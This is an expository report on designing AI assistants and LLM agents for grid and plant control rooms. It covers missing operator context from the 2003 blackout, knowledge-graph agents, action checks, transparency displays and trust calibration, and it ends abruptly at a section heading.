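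The clues also went to different people. FirstEnergy's reliability operator sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and each kept a separate handwritten log. One log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. No operator told the IT staff until 15:42, when one said, "Nothing seems to be updating on the computers." By the task force's times, that was 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council, puts the delay at more than 90 minutes and adds that no specific procedure required FirstEnergy to warn MISO that it had lost a critical function.

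Smaller lines began to fail at 15:39. At 16:05:57 the overloaded Sammis-Star line tripped, and the blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The task force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped could have prevented the blackout.

Better data alone might not have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had not kept its trees trimmed and did not routinely run contingency analysis, and MISO lacked clear authority to act. Still, the events of that afternoon suggest two requirements for any assistant that depends on such data. It needs to check that its inputs are still arriving and, if they stop, warn the operator as well as the IT department. It also needs a way to test what people tell it. The MISO operator's wrong answer about Stuart-Atlanta delayed the repair by about twenty minutes, and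 a trial run with the line out of service could have exposed the error.

### An expert system that took only readings

Advisory software has often had the opposite problem of accepting only the information it prompts for. Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, watched technicians diagnose faults with an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. The program chose each test and prompted the technician for the result. Technicians who had noticed something else, or already suspected the cause, had no way to enter that information.

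The technicians therefore mainly made observations and carried out actions for the program. When its designers had not foreseen a case, the program could follow a wrong line of inquiry, and the technicians, who were best placed to notice, had no proper way to redirect it. Technicians who kept forming their own ideas about the fault did better than those who passively supplied readings.

### How language-model agents get plant context

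A language model accepts anything an operator types, which removes one of the old limits, but it comes with no knowledge of a particular plant. Engineers in 2026 are building *agents*, in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls other programs. They supply plant context to these agents in several ways.

The simplest method is retrieval, in which a program searches procedures, manuals and reports for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. This works when one passage contains the answer, but recovering from a fault usually depends on how pieces of equipment are related, such as which standby pump can replace the failed one, which protective function will stop the plant if a tank runs low, and which valve has to open first. Those facts may be spread across a piping and instrumentation diagram (the drawing that shows every pipe, valve, sensor and control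 loop), a list of interlocks and a procedure.

A *knowledge graph* stores these facts as items joined by named links that a program can follow. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built one for a small plant that mixes liquids from several tanks. When a fault occurs, one agent retrieves the part of the graph that describes the plant's operating states and the permitted moves between them. It then picks a state to aim for, and a second agent looks up which pumps and valves belong to that state.

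*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), by the same team, calls building the graph the dominant cost of deployment. Engineers have to collect the diagrams, interlock lists, operating limits and fault catalogues and reconcile their terms. Software can extract some of this, but people still need to review whatever affects safety. Another plant can reuse the graph's general scheme but needs its own contents.

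A graph made from engineering documents describes the plant as built, so it has to be joined to live data. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) does this for a simulated chemical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. Its graph has 680 items and 1,157 links. At each decision, the search starts from the three most likely faults, the active alarms, any failed pumps and the most unusual readings, and follows links one step outwards. This keeps the model's input short. But a repair agreed by telephone raises no alarm, so a search that starts from symptoms may never reach it.

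Agents also need to run engineering software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) used MCP to connect agents to a grid simulator at RTE, the French transmission grid operator. They grouped the simulator's functions into 34 tools for tasks such as loading a network, calculating flows and testing the effect of losing each element.

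Most MCP servers treat each request independently, which would be dangerous in a grid study. An agent could take line B out of service in one request, then calculate the flows in the next on a network where B was back in service. RTE's server therefore keeps the modified network for the whole session. The results may also be too large to fit into the model's input, so the server filters them first and leaves the details available on request. This means that whoever writes the filter decides what the agent sees by default.

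In the workflow Picault and Goubet propose, the agent first shows its plan to the user, who must approve it. The server can also export the study as a script for others to check and rerun. In preliminary tests on standard networks and on RTE's own full-size grids, the system completed a multi-step security analysis, but the paper gives no success rates.

### Checking what an agent proposes

A well-informed model can still propose a bad action, so the fault-recovery systems check each proposal before it reaches the controls. In the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the agent proposes an action in a fixed format, and a separate program either accepts it or rejects it with a reason. That reason goes into the next prompt. After a set number of failures, an engineered safety fallback takes over. A specific reason, such as which limit the action would break and by how much, leads to a good proposal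 much faster than a rejection alone.

Rule checks take almost no time to run. They can confirm that a named valve exists and that the plant may move from its present state to the proposed one. They cannot detect that a temperature target is out of reach because the cooling is already at its maximum. A simulator can detect this by running the action forward on a copy of the plant, but it takes longer.

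Vyas and Mercangöz tested a stricter set of rules called ADMIT. For each action, the agent must cite evidence from a trusted record of measurements, alarms, equipment states and trends. The language model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence, so a guess is not treated as fact just because the model wrote it down. But the record includes nothing from an operator's own knowledge, so a telephone call would not count as evidence either.

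Neither kind of check makes up for missing context. Suppose each of the town's lines can carry 450 MW and an agent proposes to connect another 100 MW of customers. The simulator's network model still has line B in service, so it calculates a load of 250 MW on line A and the proposal passes. But B is out of service, and A would have to carry 500 MW. The proposal would also pass a rule that compares line loads with their limits, because the rule uses the same network model.

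### What the experiments found

In the mixing plant, Vyas and colleagues ran each of five faults ten times with each of two small language models. The newer one, GPT-4.1-mini, recovered the plant every time. The older GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs. It never left out a pump or valve that the graph called for, but it sometimes added unneeded ones or took a wrong step. When the main pump was worn, 71 of the 184 activations it ordered were unnecessary, because it kept switching on the pump that the plan was meant to avoid. The graph showed which components were needed but didn't specify that all others were forbidden. The researchers also told the agents which fault had occurred, information that operators seldom have.

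Vyas and Mercangöz left the diagnosis to software and tested 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. Without an agent, the plant shut down in 18 of them. The table gives the number of shutdowns with agents. GPT-5 nano appears twice because the researchers tested it with two procedures, one in which it could act every few minutes and one in which it acted only on new events.

| Model | No check | Second opinion from the same model | Simulator | ADMIT rules | Rules and simulator |
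|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, new events only | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Every combination did better than no agent. The checks made the most difference for the weakest model and for the agent that could act repeatedly, and asking the same model for a second opinion made both worse. Each figure comes from a single pass through the scenarios, so a difference of one or two shutdowns may be chance. Llama's improvement may also not be due entirely to the rules themselves. Without them, Llama did nothing in four simple pump failures, and filling in the structured justification they required for each action may have prompted it to act.

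One scenario shows how an agent can do harm. A drum that collects liquid at the top of the column sprang a leak, and an agent whose actions were not checked in a simulator lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 minutes with no agent. With the check, the agent took a different action, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

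The researchers also gave the model more context in six scenarios where it had failed, including details of the control loops, an operating manual and descriptions of how the process behaves. None of this helped consistently. With the knowledge graph, between zero and four of twelve runs avoided a shutdown, depending on what else the model received, and without it none of eight did. In several runs, the model kept trying to draw more liquid from a drum that was running dry, although its input included the drum's level.

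These models were small and far behind the strongest of late 2026, and a better one might well have drawn the right conclusion. The tests were also easier than real operation in some respects, since the plant's clock stopped while the agent worked and the simulator used for checking was a perfect copy of the plant. A check against an out-of-date copy would be less reliable. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) finds that power systems and three other engineering fields have the same gaps, including too little monitoring during operation and inadequate human oversight.

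### Ways for operators to enter what they know

No operator took part in the fault-recovery experiments, so they did not test how a person would add a fact. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort such facts, although its cases come from education, health care and finance. It classifies constraints by whether they are written down or exist only in professional practice, whether they are known in advance or arise during the work, and whether they are binding or preferences. Line B's outage arose this morning and is binding. An operator's dislike of complicated switching before a shift change is a preference that probably appears in no document, so somebody has to ask about it.

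A *typed constraint* is an entry in a form with fixed fields, such as "line B, out of service, until 16:00, binding". The operator can fill it in within a few seconds if the form is close at hand, and the optimiser can use the entry without interpretation. Engineers do most of the work. They have to decide which types to offer, connect each one to the calculations and keep the equipment list current. They also have to find out what operators care about, as Westerbeck and colleagues did. Operators can't enter a fact that fits none of the fields.

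A *structured log* is an ordinary log with separate fields for the equipment, the time of the event and the time of writing. It adds less work to the shift because operators already keep logs. A single entry can inform colleagues, the next shift and the assistant, which FirstEnergy's separate handwritten logs could not do. Separate time fields would also have shown when its operator wrote the 14:14 entry. However, the log can lag behind events because people tend to write it after the urgent work is over. Someone also has to keep equipment names consistent, or the software will not connect an entry to the right line.

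*Dialogue* takes the least effort from the operator at first. He or she can type or say that B is out until four and that the crew could clear the line in forty minutes if necessary. A language model can turn this into entries, including the second fact, for which a form might have no field. The operator then has to check what the software recorded, in the format that the calculation will use. If the model has to ask which of several lines the operator means, a form would have been quicker.

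The methods work better in combination. Operators can use whichever is convenient, provided that every entry becomes a typed constraint with an author and an expiry time. The state estimator can test some of these entries. When the operator reports line B out of service, the sum falls from 800 to zero and the software can show that the measurements agree. If the operator picks line A by mistake, the best fit gives a sum of 2,400, and the software should have the operator check the entry before using it. The estimator can also prompt for a missing entry. When the sum is 800, the software can try each line as out of service and prompt the operator to check the one that fits.

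Meter readings can't show when the crew will finish or whether the operator has accepted a few hours without a backup line. The expiry time matters most for entries like these. When it passes, the software should prompt the operator to check whether the entry still holds. Deleting the entry automatically could make the model show line B in service while the crew is still working on it.

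## Showing operators what the assistant knows, assumes and is doing

Operators need to see which inputs the assistant used to produce its advice. Most screens show results, such as a line load or a list of remedies, but not the readings, entries and assumptions behind them. Engineers usually call showing this information *transparency*, although the word has two nearly opposite meanings.

### Seeing into and seeing through

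In control-room research, transparency means that the operator can see what the software is trying to do, what it is doing and why. In fields such as remote-controlled robotics, it means that the operator can focus on the task without noticing the equipment. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, warn that the double meaning could lead designers to misunderstand each other. They prefer an older word, *apparency*, for the first meaning.

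Seeing-through design works well when the automation is dependable and nobody has to step in. Electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid without the driver's help, and displaying its reasoning would only distract the driver. Boeing took the same approach with MCAS, a flight-control program for the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines made it more likely to climb too steeply, so MCAS pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated a steep angle. Boeing left the program out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, and the pilots struggled against a system they had no way to follow from the cockpit. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

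*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) points out that MCAS worked as designed and failed because of bad input. The assistant in the two-line case fails in the same way.

Operators need to be aware of an assistant to accept or reject its advice, but they often don't notice parts of it. For example, they tend to read the line loads on their screens as direct measurements of the grid, although a state estimator computed many of them. This is convenient when the estimates are right, but when they are wrong, the operator needs a way to inspect the estimator.

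Skraaning and colleagues suggest a middle course, which they call *translucent* design. The operator gets a simplified account that is enough to justify relying on the software but doesn't fully explain how it works. They had found no worked-out method for designing such displays. The idea suits an optimiser that compares thousands of grid arrangements, since nobody could follow every comparison. The optimiser's inputs are easier to show, for example as a list of line statuses with the time of each entry.

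### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again within seconds but stuck open. Its light on the control panel went out, so the operators concluded that it had closed.

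In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open. The valve's indicator light was on while the control system was sending the signal to open the valve and off when the signal stopped, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

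The operators' second mistaken inference, that the reactor had plenty of water, was just as damaging. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to it. That level was high because steam in the reactor was pushing water into the pressuriser. But a high level normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. One reading did point to the open valve, because the pipe downstream of it was hot. But the valve had been leaking for some time, and the operators put the heat down to the leak.

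The presidential commission on the accident named the design of the operators' console as one of three major causes, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). The system gave no clear warnings and did not explain its actions. Hall, Joe and Miyake (2023) also mention a lack of simulator training for abnormal situations. The US regulator later required plants to install indicators that directly show whether such valves are open.

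A label reading "close signal sent" would have been accurate, whereas an unlit lamp left the operators to infer the rest. Any value an assistant displays may likewise be a command, a measurement, a manual entry or the result of a calculation, and each can be wrong in a different way. For the town on two lines, many screens would use the same typeface for 400 MW on line A, which is a measurement, "B in service", which is an old entry, and 200 MW on line A, which is a calculation that depends on that entry.

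Measurements can be wrong too, as the 737 MAX crashes showed. Marking them is useful because an operator who doubts a measurement has to check a sensor, while one who doubts a calculated load has to check what went into the calculation.

### The agent-transparency model

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the best-known scheme for displays that let operators see into an assistant's workings in 2014. Their *Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency* (SAT) model follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Each level includes the information from the one below. The right-hand column applies the model to the two lines before anyone has entered B's outage. In this example, as before, each line can carry 450 MW, and the evening peak is forecast at 470 MW, give or take 20.

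| Level | What the display shows | In the two-line case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's goal, its status and its current action or proposal | Keep the town supplied within the lines' limits; no action proposed |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the proposal, including constraints and priorities | Line A carries 200 MW, less than half its limit |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | Line A will carry 235 MW at the peak, give or take 10 |

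This display covers all three levels and is wrong at each. Its figures agree because they all depend on the same status for line B, and that agreement could make the operator more confident in them. The uncertainty shown at level 3 covers only the forecast, not the chance that a line is out. A designer who uses the model should therefore also show the inputs, especially those that nobody has measured.

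In Joseph Lyons's 2013 model, a machine should convey information about itself and also its understanding of the person. If an operator has just reported an outage, for example, the software would display what it recorded.

### What experiments say about the model

Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on SAT and concluded that it was too early to base designs on the model. More transparency sometimes improved performance, but not consistently from one level to the next. The effects on trust were sometimes convincing and sometimes limited to one part of an experiment. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and those on situation awareness were small or absent.

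They also found that research teams had interpreted the levels differently, putting the same kind of information at level 1 in one display and at level 2 in another. Even displays from the laboratory that created the model were inconsistent. Two experiments on "level 2" may therefore have tested different things. The lack of a baseline condition also made it hard to judge how much the model's displays helped. Nearly all the tasks were military and had one person overseeing drones or robots, unlike the work of a crew running a power plant.

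A broader review gave a more favourable picture. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments on any form of seeing-into transparency in safety-critical work. They narrowed more than 1,500 papers down to 17 and sorted them by what the participants had to do:

- *Respond to proposals* (six papers). Participants generally got better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones, and their workload did not rise. The effect on speed varied.
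- *Supervise automation and step in when necessary* (five papers). Most results were moderately positive, with faster responses and lower workload.
- *Only monitor* (six papers). The results showed no clear pattern.

This is encouraging for advisory software, because grid operators who use an assistant mostly respond to its proposals. But 12 of the 17 papers used students or other people without experience of the job, and some samples were as small as ten. The papers also reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to combine the results into a single estimate.

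Later work suggests that the kind of information matters. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automated advice more accurately when transparency was greater. One of two experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* displayed a confidence estimate next to each recommendation, which brought no benefit. A confidence figure gives the operator nothing to check, because "80% confident" looks the same whether the doubt comes from the weather forecast or from a line whose status nobody has confirmed.

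### Three experiments with licensed nuclear crews

The tests closest to control-room work are three experiments with licensed operating crews, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019). The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room that runs a model of the whole plant.

The first two dealt with component-level automation. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) defines the main types. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the plant's current state. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, limitations keep values within their operating range, and protections keep them from crossing safety limits. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. A crew that sees a valve move may not know which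 of these moved it, or whether a colleague did.

The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the component concerned, and separate pages gave details of controllers and programs. Crews also received verbal messages about what the automation was doing. With this information, they responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the process and achieved more of their assigned goals, such as completing a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex.

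The effect on situation awareness depended on the content of the messages. In the first experiment, the feedback included which equipment had failed but not why, and the crews' ratings of their own awareness didn't change. In the second, ratings improved when the verbal feedback included the cause. Van de Merwe and colleagues caution that the questionnaire may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The gains in speed and detection are stronger evidence because they don't rely on self-ratings.

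The third experiment, in 2009, tested automated procedures. A program called Plant Automation took the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power. If it met a problem, it paused and kept the plant as it was until an operator fixed the problem and pressed "Continue". Johnsen (2011), in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, reproduces Jamieson's slides of the displays. One display showed the program's completed and planned activities as circles, with details of the current step and any alarms. Another divided the start-up procedure into sectors so that operators could see how far the program had got. Without these displays, crews had to work out the plant's state from process readings alone.

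The benefits did not carry over. According to Van de Merwe and colleagues, the experiment showed no difference in situation awareness, workload, goals achieved or the crews' ratings of their own performance. With the transparent displays, crews detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks. Judged only by the crews' opinions, the displays would still have seemed successful. According to Jamieson's slides, they increased trust in the automation and operators liked them, although the operators wanted more control and found the program's strategy unclear when it paused.

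Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that crews had too little capacity to watch both the program and the plant, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the process. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in several ways. The third had a different kind of automation, put most of the new information on separate screens and used a program that was new to the operators and controlled the whole plant. It also varied staffing, overview displays and the difficulty of the scenarios. It is therefore unclear whether the same information would have helped if it had been next to the pumps and valves.

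Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent, as many assistants now in development do. For now, the safer design is to put information about the assistant on the diagrams that operators already watch. The displays that worked had this feature, and a separate page for the assistant may draw attention away from the process.

### Giving people the adviser's inputs

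People may not need to see an adviser's reasoning if they can see the facts it starts from. *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2022) tested this at the Georgia Institute of Technology with 90 people recruited online. Each played a spacecraft commander who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer". The computer's answers were fixed in advance and always correct.

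The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. A third of the participants saw only charts of the proposed landing path. Another third also saw the conditions behind the proposal (satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry). The rest saw the same information and had to answer a question about each condition. In each third, some participants also had to mark every chart as good, bad or doubtful. After some practice, everybody made ten landing decisions, first alone and then again after seeing the computer's verdict.

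Participants who saw the conditions tended to agree with the computer 80–95% of the time before they knew its answer, compared with 60–85% for those who saw only the charts. Rating the charts didn't improve agreement significantly, and it made the task more frustrating.

Seeing the conditions did not significantly improve the final decisions. After the computer gave its verdict, every group agreed with it about 90% of the time, because participants with less information changed their minds more often. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that overall performance improved. It also says that context reduced over-reliance, but the computer was never wrong, so accepting its advice never led to a mistake. The experiment did show that people given the adviser's inputs can more often reach the right answer by themselves. They would need that ability to catch a wrong recommendation, but the study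 did not test whether they would catch one.

Participants also saw exactly the same conditions as the computer, whereas an operator who knows that line B is out can check a list of inputs for the error.

### One answer, an explained answer or several options

Suppose somebody has now entered B's outage. The crew expects to finish at 16:00, and the town will need 470 MW at 18:00. Line A can carry only 450 MW, so it will overload if the job runs more than two hours late. An assistant can present its advice in three ways.

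A *single recommendation* might read "Move 40 MW of the town's load to the neighbouring substation before 18:00". It is the quickest to read, but it doesn't show that the advice depends on the repair running late. An operator who has just heard that the crew is ahead of schedule has no obvious reason to connect that news with the recommendation.

A *recommendation with an explanation* would add that line A would carry 470 MW if B were still out at 18:00. The operator can then compare that assumption with the news from the crew. An explanation such as "line A will exceed its limit" sounds just as reasonable but is less useful because it leaves the assumption out. Developers often explain complex machine-learning models afterwards, using a simpler model that approximates the original, so the explanation is itself an inference and may not match how the software reached its answer.

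The computer scientist Tim Miller argued for another approach in 2023. People given a recommendation, he wrote, tend to accept or dismiss it without weighing the evidence, and an explanation often just defends the machine's choice. In what he calls *evaluative AI*, the software doesn't recommend anything. It gives evidence for and against each option, including options that the person suggests. For the evening peak, the screen could show this:

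| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the crew | No switching; line A carries 235 MW if B is back | Line A is 20 MW over its limit if B is still out |
| Move 40 MW to the neighbouring substation | Line A stays within its limit even if B is out | Extra switching; more load on the neighbouring substation |
| Ask the crew to stop early and restore B | Both lines are available for the peak | The repair is unfinished and needs another outage |

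An operator who hears from the crew can use the news at once, because the table shows where the return time matters. But the operator has to read six statements instead of one. Miller argued for the proposal from earlier research and did not test it with control-room operators.

Viebahn and colleagues describe how TenneT's GridOptions shows operators a table with a row of figures for each strategy. For every time step of the day, the table gives the highest line load, with and without the loss of one element, and the amount of switching needed. Yellow and red mark loads above a warning threshold. In one example, the operators' preferred arrangement leaves lines overloaded for many hours if an element fails, while an alternative removes the overload in all but one time step. Operators can open the detailed loads for any hour and see the changes at each substation in the same graphic style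 as their usual control system.

Unlike Miller's proposal, the tool mainly evaluates strategies that the software found, although the developers also compare these with strategies operators already know. Viebahn and colleagues report that showing the trade-offs helps gain operators' acceptance, since people used to software that only identifies problems may not trust software that offers solutions. However, acceptance does not mean that operators make better decisions, and the nuclear crews in the third experiment also liked their displays.

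Offering several options doesn't protect against a wrong input that they all share. If the model still had B in service, every option the operator compared would be based on that error.

### When more information is too much

Every addition to a display takes time to read. Bond compared low, medium and high transparency in a fishing task with autonomous systems. Adding information changed neither performance nor situation awareness, but participants became overwhelmed as the amount increased. Skraaning and colleagues expect any design that reveals everything about advanced automation to overwhelm operators too.

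More information does not always overload operators, though. Only two of the papers that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found a rise in workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other, the researchers attributed the rise to the amount of text. In the first two nuclear experiments, crews rated the work as less complex when they had more information. They no longer had to work out which automatic device had acted, so the displays probably saved more effort than they required.

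Tatasciore and colleagues found that people who chose how much the system showed them were no more accurate than people given a fixed level of transparency. Choosing also takes attention, and an operator who doesn't suspect that a line status is wrong has no reason to ask for more detail about it. The assistant should therefore always show the items that can invalidate a recommendation, and can provide the full calculation on request.

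The designer can also keep most of these items small. A line whose status nobody has measured could appear dashed instead of solid, with the age of the entry beside it. A written warning would appear only when the measurements don't match the model or an expected input stops arriving.

### A display for the two lines

The mock display below shows the two lines at 10:40, twenty minutes after the repair crew's telephone call. The operator has taken line B out of service, but nobody has entered this yet. The assistant last ran its calculation at 10:35.

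| On the screen | Source | Age | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Line A:** 400 MW measured, 200 MW calculated | Meter; network model | 4 seconds; 5 minutes | Differ by 200 MW |
| **Line B:** 0 MW measured, 200 MW calculated | Meter; network model | 4 seconds; 5 minutes | Differ by 200 MW |
| **Line B status:** assumed in service | Entered by hand | 12 days | Readings fit "out of service"; please check |
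| **Line B breaker signal:** none | No automatic link | – | Missing input |
| **Outages entered today:** none | Operators' entries | Last update 06:10 | Later telephone calls may be missing |
| **Town's demand at 18:00:** 470 MW | Forecast | 1 hour 40 minutes | – |
| **Advice:** no action on line A | Calculated with B in service | 5 minutes | On hold until B's status is confirmed |
| **If B is out at 18:00:** 470 MW on line A | Calculated with B out of service | 5 minutes | 20 MW over the limit |

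The operator doesn't need to see this as a table. The measured and calculated loads belong beside each line on the network diagram, and B would be dashed because its status is an assumption. The warning about B would be the most prominent item. The last two rows would appear next to each other so the operator can see how much the advice depends on one entry.

The software shouldn't change B's status automatically, since faulty meters could produce the same readings and the operator can settle the matter in seconds. It puts the advice on hold because "no action" would otherwise look like a normal result.

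Missing inputs are the hardest part to display. Software can list only those that someone configured it to expect, such as a breaker signal or a log entry, and it cannot detect that it lacks information from a telephone call. The outage row therefore includes the time of the last update. If it said only "No outages", operators could mistake a lack of reports for a fact about the grid. FirstEnergy's operators made a similar mistake in 2003 when they took a lack of alarms to mean that nothing had happened.

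At 10:42 the operator confirms that B is out. The line on the diagram changes to "out of service, entered 10:42", and the warning about the mismatch disappears once the new calculation agrees with the meters. The advice is now marked "calculated 10:43 with B out of service", so the operator knows that the assistant has used the entry. The missing input is now the time the crew expects to finish.

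## Setting how far operators should rely on the assistant

At 10:43 the operator of the two lines can see that the assistant's new calculation includes line B's outage, but still has to decide how much weight to give the advice. That depends partly on how often the assistant has been right in similar conditions and partly on how much the advice adds to what the operator already knows.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

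Trusting an assistant is different from relying on it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what the operator does with the assistant's output. An operator may trust an assistant but not use it because it takes too long to start, or doubt it but follow its advice because there is no time to work out an alternative. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show how operators will act.

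In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two ways of getting reliance wrong. *Misuse* means relying on automation that can't do the job well, and *disuse* means rejecting automation that can. As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

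*Calibrated trust* matches how dependable the assistant is in the present situation. Lee and See also say that trust has good *resolution* if it changes noticeably when the assistant's ability changes. It has *functional specificity* if the operator distinguishes between functions, such as an excellent load forecast and an outdated outage list. It has *temporal specificity* if it follows changes from moment to moment. Trust with all these qualities would be higher for the 10:43 advice than for the 10:35 advice, although the same program produced both.

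Choosing sceptical staff won't necessarily lead to the right level of reliance. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This may be because trusting people adjust their trust better.

### What a 95% success rate hides

Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 recommendations and 95% of them were right. The hypothetical figures below separate the recommendations made while an outage was still unrecorded from the rest.

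| Condition | Recommendations | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outages entered | 950 | 2 | 99.8% |
| An outage not yet entered | 50 | 48 | 4% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

An operator who gives every recommendation a 95% chance of being right may be calibrated on average, but that figure is far too high for recommendations that follow an unrecorded telephone call and too low for the rest. Checking 50 recommendations at random would find about two or three errors, while checking the 50 that followed such a call would find 48. The operator can identify those 50 because he or she took the calls.

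Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise a similar objection to scores for how well people and AI perform together. A good overall score can hide failures in a subset of cases. The scores also can't be calculated until the right answers are known, so they can't help an operator decide whether to follow the advice on the screen. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for success rates under conditions that an operator can recognise at the time, such as "within an hour of an unplanned outage".

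### Counting the same evidence twice

An assistant with complete and correct inputs may still add little, because the operator may have seen the same weather forecast and load curve. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models the benefit of advice as the value of its new information minus the harm done by combining it badly with what the person already knew.

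The detailed version of the model makes these assumptions:

- The task is to estimate a quantity, such as tonight's load, and the cost of an error grows with its square.
- The evidence consists of many small clues with independent errors. The operator has some of them, the assistant has some, and each forecasts the average of its own clues.
- The operator knows how accurate each forecast is but treats their errors as unrelated, even when both rest on some of the same clues. Psychologists call this *correlation neglect*, and several experiments have found it.

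The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the assistant's clues that the operator already has. Precision is one divided by the squared error, so a more accurate forecast has a higher precision. Let h be the precision of the operator's forecast, a that of the assistant's, and k that of prior knowledge, such as the usual load on a weekday. If T = k + h + a, the operator who combines them in this way can expect a squared error of

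1/T + 2λa/T²

The operator expects only the first term. The second is the price of the overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero.

Amin and colleagues derive from this that even a weak assistant improves the operator's forecast if the overlap is below one half. Above one half, the assistant helps only if a is greater than (2λ − 1)(k + h), and a weaker one makes the forecast worse. A good enough assistant forecasts better alone than the operator does with its help, because the operator still gives too much weight to evidence already counted. At very high overlap, the pair never beats the better of the two working alone. If prior knowledge and the operator's own clues are equally informative, this happens above 75% overlap.

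All these harms come from misjudging the overlap. A person who accounted for it correctly would do at least as well with the advice as without it, and at least as well as the assistant alone.

### Two forecasts of one load

Suppose the operator and the assistant each forecast the load on line A for later in the day. Both have a typical error of 10 MW, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Since the two are equally accurate, the overlap is also 0.8. For simplicity, we give prior knowledge no weight.

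Each precision is 1/10² = 0.01, so T = 0.02. The first term is 1/0.02 = 50, and the second is 2 × 0.8 × 0.01 / 0.02² = 40. An operator who assumes the forecasts are independent expects an error of √50, or about 7.1 MW. The actual error is √90, or about 9.5 MW, only half a megawatt less than with one forecast.

Averaging is still the right way to combine two equally good forecasts, but the operator's mistake is to be too confident in the result. Suppose the average is 430 MW, line A can carry 450 MW, and forecast errors are normally distributed. If the standard deviation of the error is 7.1 MW, the chance of overload is about 0.2%. If it is 9.5 MW, the chance is about 1.8%. An operator could reasonably accept a 0.2% risk without a backup plan but refuse a 1.8% risk.

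A weaker assistant makes the combined forecast worse. If the assistant's error is 20 MW and the overlap is still 0.8, the operator gives the assistant's forecast a fifth of the weight and expects an error of 8.9 MW, but the actual error is 10.3 MW, slightly more than the operator's own. At this overlap, the combined forecast is more accurate than either one alone only when the assistant's error is between about 9.3 and 13 MW.

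The model suits load forecasts better than outages because it requires that no single clue outweigh the rest, and line B's status alone changes the load on line A by 200 MW. An assistant that beats the pair on average can still be badly wrong when information about an outage is missing, so these results are a poor argument for letting it act alone. The paper is also purely theoretical, and Amin and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure overlap in practice.

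### Agreement after sharing

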